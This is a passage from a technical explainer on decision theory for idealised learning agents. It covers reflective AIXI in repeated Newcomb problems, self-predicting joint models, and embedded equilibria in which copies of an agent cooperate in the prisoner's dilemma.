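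p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

Raising p from 0 to 1 increases the expected content of the opaque box by 10(2α − 1) dollars but gives up $1, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy both above and below this threshold.

This is weaker evidence about learning than it may seem, because Aryal and colleagues give the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say it has nothing to learn. Since the environment is known, the worst case is the only case, so pessimism doesn't affect the result. An ordinary agent that knew the same things and compared policies by expected reward would also one-box.

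There is also a question about the standard by which to judge a learner. Theorists often use *regret*, the amount by which the best alternative would have beaten what the learner got. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that chooses the first option with probability p has an expected reward of

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

The agent's reward rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. Minimising regret would still require p = 0, because the actions the agent does not take are worth less at that value. The paper describes this requirement as undesirable because it makes the agent minimise its own reward.

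Asymptotic optimality, the property that makes Thompson sampling useful in unknown games, can have the same drawback. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes for all rounds before the first one. An agent that takes only the opaque box and always finds a million dollars in it isn't asymptotically optimal, because it could earn $1,000 more in each round by taking both boxes. If an agent takes both and always finds the opaque box empty, it is asymptotically optimal, since it earns as much as its environment allows, even though that is a thousandth of what the first agent earns.

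### When the predictor reads the history

So far, reflective AIXI has maximized only its reward in the current round. An agent that also values future rewards can one-box even if it is certain of the prediction hypothesis. The predictor runs the agent's policy on the actual history, which includes the agent's past choices, so the current choice can affect later predictions.

Consider a policy that one-boxes until it has taken both boxes once, and takes both boxes ever after. The predictor therefore fills the box until the first lapse and leaves it empty from then on. With discount factor δ, and values rescaled as before, sticking to the policy is worth $1,000,000. A lapse brings $1,001,000 in the current round and $1,000 in every later one, which is worth

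(1 − δ) × 1,001,000 + δ × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × δ.

Sticking to the policy is at least as good as lapsing if δ is 1/1000 or more. At δ = 0.9, a lapse reduces the value from $1,000,000 to $101,000. After a lapse, the opaque box stays empty whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is best. The policy is therefore optimal after every history, and an agent that follows it has no false beliefs.

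This is the same causal reasoning as with a grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it gives the agent no reason to one-box in a round that both sides know is the last. The choice in the second-to-last round then can't affect the box in the last round, so the agent takes both boxes there too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

A policy could also respond to a lapse by taking both boxes for one round and then going back to one-boxing, rather than forfeiting the million permanently. A lapse then gains $1,000 immediately and costs $999,000 in the next round, so the policy is optimal if δ is at least 1/999. An agent that occasionally lapses by accident would lose the million for one round per lapse instead of for every future round.

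The simpler learners can use the same policy if their state records whether they have just lapsed. One-boxing normally and two-boxing right after a lapse is then ratifiable, in Bell and colleagues' sense, when δ is at least 1/999, so their theorem no longer leaves two-boxing as the only possible end point. The learner in their own Newcomb problem had only one state, so it could not treat a lapse differently from any other round.

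But always taking both boxes also remains optimal. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty whatever the history, so one-boxing would never change that. Reflective AIXI can follow either policy with correct beliefs, so which one it follows depends on the oracle, as in the stag hunt.

If the predictor ignores the actual history and fills every box in advance, perhaps by simulating the whole sequence of rounds, no choice affects any later box. Taking both boxes then gains an extra $1,000 in every round, whatever the discount factor, and is the only best response.

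A deterministic agent can't tell from its own play which of these predictors it faces. As long as it follows its policy, the simulated history is the same as the real one, so both predictors fill the same boxes. Suppose the agent follows the policy that one-boxes until its first lapse, and let u be the weight it gives to the predictor that reads the history, with the rest on the one that filled the boxes in advance. After a lapse, the first predictor would leave every later box empty, while the second has already filled them all. Weighing the two, the agent has no reason to lapse if

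u × δ ≥ 1/1000.

At δ = 0.9, the agent keeps one-boxing if u is at least 1/900.

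## Agents that predict their own actions, and cooperation between copies

Reflective AIXI can't treat its own choice as evidence, because its hypotheses take the action as an input and don't assign it a probability. A *joint model* predicts the agent's actions together with its percepts. When the agent cooperates, hypotheses that predicted cooperation gain weight, and their other predictions about the world become more probable, including those about what a copy of the agent will do. An agent with a joint model can therefore follow evidential decision theory while keeping its reflective oracle.

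### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

An agent that makes a sequence of choices has to decide what to condition on. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter set out the options in 2015. An *action-evidential* agent predicts the next percept given the history and its next action. A *policy-evidential* agent conditions on the whole policy it intends to follow. A causal agent, like AIXI, updates only on percepts.

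The toxin puzzle shows how the two evidential versions can differ. The scanner reads the agent's intention at midnight, and the agent would drink the toxin at noon. An action-evidential agent predicts the scanner's reading from what it does before midnight. Planning to drink at noon doesn't change that prediction, so the plan only adds a few hours of illness. A policy-evidential agent treats the plan as evidence about the reading, so planning to drink looks better. Wyeth and Hutter call the action-evidential rule "somewhat short-sighted" because it ignores the agent's intended later decisions. Most work on joint models still uses it, partly because the policy version is hard to formalise for long sequences.

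### A joint model without a reflective oracle

Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which applies AIXI's simplicity prior to programs that generate the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The agent plans with the action-evidential rule. A program's weight depends on how well it predicted both the agent's actions and the percepts. No program in the class is known to generate the agent's actions, so the mixture is not guaranteed to learn to predict the sequence.

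Learning can provably fail even if every percept copies the action before it. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct percepts falls to 0 as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's usual mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and the actions don't affect that hypothesis's weight.

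The damaging sequence is uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever act that way. They also prove that if the mixture's predictions are rescaled at each step to sum to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

A reflective oracle removes the difficulty because the machine that produces the agent's actions is then in the agent's own hypothesis class. There is therefore no reason to treat those actions as an adversary's.

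### An agent that predicts what it will do next

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines the oracle with a joint model, which is a mixture of all the completed oracle machines that produce sequences of actions and percepts. For each action available now, the agent conditions the mixture on that action and calculates the expected total reward, then takes the action with the highest result. It predicts its later actions with the same mixture that it uses for everything else, rather than planning them.

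The one-step rule comes from an earlier agent, Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023. Self-AIXI keeps two separate mixtures, one over environments and one over its own possible policies. Its convergence results assume that the second mixture includes the agent's real policy, but Catt and colleagues gave no class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues, who proved the convergence theorem for known games, later used a reflective oracle to construct such a class. Meulemans and colleagues obtained a similar result independently.

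An agent benefits from predicting its own actions when something might interfere with them. In Wyeth's example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A self-predicting agent can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

But an agent can also trust itself too little. Wyeth describes one that wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but could also choose to drown once in the water. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. An agent that plans ahead values jumping in at 1, since it would then choose to swim. A one-step agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim values jumping in at 0.4, so it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

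Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may underrate actions it doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that planning any fixed number of steps ahead can fail for a similar reason. For some choice of the programming language behind the simplicity prior, there is a computable environment in which such an agent never comes to act optimally by the standards of its own model. This failure goes away if the number of steps grows without limit.

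Wyeth also finds that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. He concludes that they differ mostly in inductive bias. However, this bias can decide how an agent acts when it faces its copy. If the fraction is one in a thousand, one can give a 99% chance that the copy cooperates after the agent defects, while the other gives 0.1%. Wyeth has not studied games between copies, though he suspects that they call for a cooperative oracle.

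### Universes as hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues do study such games. Their agents' hypotheses are *universes*, each containing both the agent and its environment. The agent updates its mixture of universes on its actions and percepts, and follows the best policy according to the mixture's predictions of percepts given actions. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy an *embedded best response*.

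In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating if the other player's action is fixed.

For example, suppose the agent considers only two programs, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and thinks it is equally likely to be running either. It assigns probability 0.6 to the other player being a copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes the other player's program is drawn independently from the same two, with equal probability. This gives four possible universes, one for each pairing of the players' programs.

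| The agent's program | The other player's program | Prior weight | Functional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.4 | 0.68 bits |
| Defect | Defect | 0.4 | 0.68 bits |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 | −1.32 bits |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | −1.32 bits |

The correlation between the two players' actions is 0.6. If the agent cooperates, only the universes in the first and third rows remain, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 and cooperation is worth 1.6. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2, and defection is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent with the same prior doesn't update on its action, so it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way. It values cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, so it defects.

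The last column measures how much a universe's two halves have to do with each other. For a universe with policy π and environment ν, Meulemans and colleagues define its degree of functional similarity as

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of the universes that contain each half. In the first row this is log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. The average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is about 0.28 bits here. If it is zero, the prior is *decoupled*, and the agent behaves exactly like one that takes its actions as inputs.

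Functional similarity also affects prediction. If the true universe has prior weight w, the total prediction loss is at most log(1/w). When both players cooperate, this bound is 1.32 bits with the joint prior and 2 bits with separate priors for the two programs, again a difference of 0.68 bits. The joint prior has a worse bound when the players differ, but its predictions are never worse on average if universes are weighted by the joint prior.

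### Learning that the other player is a copy

In the four-universe example, the agent starts out believing that it probably faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues show that two copies can also learn to cooperate when they start out less sure of this. The copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates to influence later rounds.

Each player assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other runs the same deterministic program as itself, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's program was drawn independently from a large class. The players are in fact identical and break ties in the same fixed way, so they always do the same thing. Every round in which their actions match is evidence that the other player is a copy, because an unrelated program might have acted differently.

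Let m be the probability that an unrelated program would have acted as the other player has so far. The copy hypothesis then has probability

c = α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

With these payoffs, c is also the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, minus the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is better if c is above 1/2.

For example, let α be 0.3. Suppose that one fifth of the unrelated programs, by weight, defect forever against a player that defects. Suppose also that in each round, half of the others that have not yet cooperated do so.

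| Round | Chance that an unrelated program would have matched so far | Probability of facing a copy | Choice of both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | Cooperate |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Cooperate |

From the third round on, the players cooperate forever, since m can only fall further. If they had kept defecting, m would have approached 0.2, so players with α at or below 1/6 never reach the threshold and always defect. Whether the players come to cooperate therefore depends on the prior, as in the repeated Newcomb problem.

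The fixed rule for ties also matters, because a reflective oracle may randomise at a tie. If one player then cooperated while the other defected, that single mismatch would permanently rule out the possibility that the other player is a deterministic copy.

### Does the simplicity prior favour copies?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true of any single pair of different agents, but there are many such pairs, and their weights add up.

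Suppose the instruction "use the same program for the other player" takes five bits. Then, for any program the agent runs, the universe where the other player is a copy has about 1/32 of the total weight of all the universes where the agent runs that program. So α is about 1/32, and two copies learn to cooperate only if programs that defect forever against a defector have a total weight below 1/31. Defecting forever is about the simplest thing a program can do, so this condition is far from certain to hold. The argument is stronger when the players share a richer history, because two players that have given the same long series of elaborate responses are much more likely to be copies than two that have only defected.

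Meulemans and colleagues prove a general theorem that supports part of their argument. It shows that the simplicity prior over universes is always coupled, whichever programming language and oracle it uses, and that some universes have arbitrarily high functional similarity. The proof uses the fact that an agent and an environment built from the same complicated subroutine need only one description of it. But the theorem doesn't establish how likely the agent is to face a copy, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that even a strongly coupled prior can make exactly the same predictions as a decoupled one.

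### What if both programs are known?

The agent's action is evidence about the copy's only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. In each of these universes, the players choose independently given the history, and separate oracle calls use separate coins. So if the agent knew its universe, and its program gave both actions some probability, its action would tell it nothing about the copy's.

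Suppose the agent knows that it faces a copy and that both cooperate with the same probability θ, which it thinks is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it cooperates, θ is probably 0.9, and the copy cooperates with probability 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. Cooperation is worth 1.64 and defection 1.36, so the agent cooperates.

The copy cooperates too, and the odds in favour of θ = 0.9 rise to 81 to 1. The gap between the two conditional probabilities then shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.08. Cooperation is worth about 1.80 and defection 2.64. Both players are as certain as before that they are copies, but they defect because one more action is now only weak evidence about θ.

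After both players defect, the odds return to even and they cooperate again. They alternate forever, which neither value of θ would produce, so this agent lacks a grain of truth. A larger class would include a universe in which the players alternate, and the agent could learn that it is in that universe. It would then expect the copy to match it in every round. But it could no longer infer from this what the copy does in rounds when the agent itself departs from the pattern.

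### Actions that the agent never takes

As the mixture converges to the true universe, the agent learns what accompanies each action it keeps taking. If it regularly takes both actions by flipping its own coins, it learns that the copy's choice doesn't depend on those flips. It can only continue to expect a correlation between its action and the copy's for actions it hardly ever takes.

An evidential agent still has to evaluate these actions, and it can't condition on an event of probability 0. Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives every finite history positive probability. Adding one universe that behaves completely at random to the mixture is enough. The reflective mixture in Wyeth's proposal also has this property, but he leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability close to 0, as it might if the agent read its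 own source code.

The answer depends on which universes remain once the agent conditions on the unlikely action. Suppose both copies have cooperated for so long that the agent is nearly certain both will cooperate again. Cooperation is then worth almost exactly 2, while the value of defection depends on how the agent divides the small remaining probability among the other outcomes.

| Universes in which the agent defects | Value of defecting | Better choice |
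|---|---|---|
| The copy defects too | 1 | Cooperate |
| The copy flips a fair coin | 2 | Nearly a tie |
| The copy still cooperates | 3 | Defect |

In the learning example above, every matching round makes the copy hypothesis more probable, whichever action the agent conditions on, so the first row eventually dominates. The agent keeps cooperating because it expects that if it defected, the other agent would too. It never tests this expectation, just as a one-boxer with a deterministic policy never tests the action hypothesis.

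### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues build their concept of equilibrium around these untested beliefs. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own joint model, and the model is right about everything that actually happens. For an action of probability 0, the model's predictions are the limit of those from a sequence of models that give the action a small positive probability.

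Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Suppose that in the agents' models, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. An agent then predicts that if it defects, the other player will too. This prediction stays the same as ε shrinks to 0, so cooperation is the best response, and both players cooperate. If ε were instead the probability that the agent defects alone, defection would be the best response in the limit. Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

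No player randomises in any equilibrium of the single game. The model must agree with what happens, and the players would randomise independently, so the other player would be just as likely to cooperate whichever action the first player took. Defecting would then be worth 1 more than cooperating. This equilibrium concept differs from Nash equilibrium only in how it treats actions that the players don't take.

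It is therefore narrower than one of its sources, Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, a joint distribution over all the players' actions in which every action with positive probability is best given what it indicates about the others' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player could cooperate half the time, with the two players' actions matching three-quarters of the time. Either action would then have an expected payoff of 1.5, so this is a dependency equilibrium, but players who randomize independently can't produce it.

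The subjective version lets each player have its own beliefs about actions not taken. In an *embedded equilibrium*, all players share one distribution over the universes they consider possible, perhaps because they are genetically related or a designer made them identical. A player that considers an action of probability 0 infers that it is in one of the other universes, and uses the shared distribution to predict what the other players do there. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable distribution, but some embedded equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, are not Nash equilibria.

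The main convergence theorem covers players who repeat a known game forever and see each other's actions. If each player's mixture has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, where ε measures the error in their beliefs. If all players also use the same mixture, their play comes to resemble an approximate embedded equilibrium. Neither result implies cooperation, since players who always defect also satisfy the theorem.

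Exploration makes cooperation harder to maintain. Suppose two cooperating copies explore by flipping separate coins, and each defects in 1% of rounds as a result. Once they have learned this, each copy expects the other to cooperate 99% of the time, even in rounds when it defects itself. Defection is then worth 2.98 and cooperation 1.98, so both would rather defect. Meulemans and colleagues recommend more exploration, because it can correct false beliefs about untaken actions, and suggest adapting Thompson sampling to joint models. But exploring with separate coins also removes the evidence that supports cooperation between copies, which a shared coin would preserve.

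### Which universes can the agent consider?

The convergence theorem requires a mixture that includes universes containing the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues first construct this mixture with an ordinary reflective oracle, much as for reflective AIXI. The class of universes it covers includes those containing any number of these agents, even if the agents plan over an infinite future.

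They also propose a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about a mixture ρ of all machines that use it, rather than about a single machine: "after history h, does ρ give the next bit b a probability greater than p?" As before, the oracle may randomise only if that probability equals p. The agent's predictions thus help determine the behaviour they predict, and showing that a consistent oracle exists again requires a fixed-point argument. There may be more than one such oracle.

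The new oracle has the advantage of not assigning made-up outputs to machines that run forever. The probability left unassigned adds nothing to the mixture, as in the usual theory of prediction with a simplicity prior.

In return, all agents must use the same prior, whereas agents sharing a reflective oracle can have different ones. Before outputting each bit, a machine must also set a limit on how many questions it will ask. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future. The agents can still plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes, and their policies then approach best responses to their beliefs.

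### Cooperation from a false causal belief

Reflective AIXI can also cooperate with its copy, even though it has no joint model. Meulemans and colleagues show this in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agent isn't told how the game works. One of its hypotheses is that the other player's action copies its own. If this hypothesis has prior weight α, the agent learns to cooperate under the same condition on α as the agent with the joint model.

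This is the action hypothesis from the Newcomb problem in another setting. The agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its action causes the copy's action. An agent with a joint model can cooperate while correctly believing that neither player affects the other. Meulemans and colleagues think the joint model's prior is also easier to justify, because a universe with two identical agents is simple, while an environment that copies the agent's action is an ad hoc addition.

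When the players don't know the rules of the game, however, the two kinds of agent have the same possible subjective equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective equilibrium if the players have suitable beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently, such as beliefs from a dogmatic prior. The concept then rules out almost nothing, so any further restrictions on the agents' behavior must come from the prior.

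### The causal theorist's objection

A causal theorist can accept everything in the four-universe example and still object to cooperating. The agent knows that in each universe the other player's program is already fixed and that defecting would get it 1 more. It cooperates because cooperating is evidence that it is in a better universe, although its choice doesn't affect which universe it is in.

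Meulemans and colleagues reply that the objection assumes the agent could act differently while the rest of the universe stayed the same. An agent that is part of the universe can't take this for granted. If its program always cooperates, it could defect only in a different universe, and the other player, if it shares the program, would defect there too. On their account, these agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Classical game theory also makes an assumption about untaken actions, namely that the other players' policies would stay the same.

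The reply is strongest for deterministic copies, whose program rules out the other action. If the program randomises, both actions are possible in the same universe, and the causal theorist can compare them without changing anyone's program. But an agent that knows the universe then agrees with the causal theorist anyway, because its own action gives it no evidence about the copy's.

An agent with the joint model can use either the evidential or the causal rule, even when its copies are deterministic, because both rules work with the same universes. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential rule for two reasons: it opens new ways to cooperate, and it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily predict the effects of interventions. A causal theorist can accept the second reason as a matter of convenience. The first reason depends on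 judging agents by how well copies do together, which is what causal and evidential theorists dispute.

An agent following the evidential rule also acts on every correlation in its prior, whatever the origin. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior can link a policy to an environment that doesn't resemble it. In Spohn's smoking-gene example, an agent unsure whether it has the gene could treat smoking as evidence that it does, and abstain, whereas Spohn would smoke. He would cooperate with a copy only because a common decision causes both actions, and conditional probabilities alone don't show whether a correlation arises in this way.
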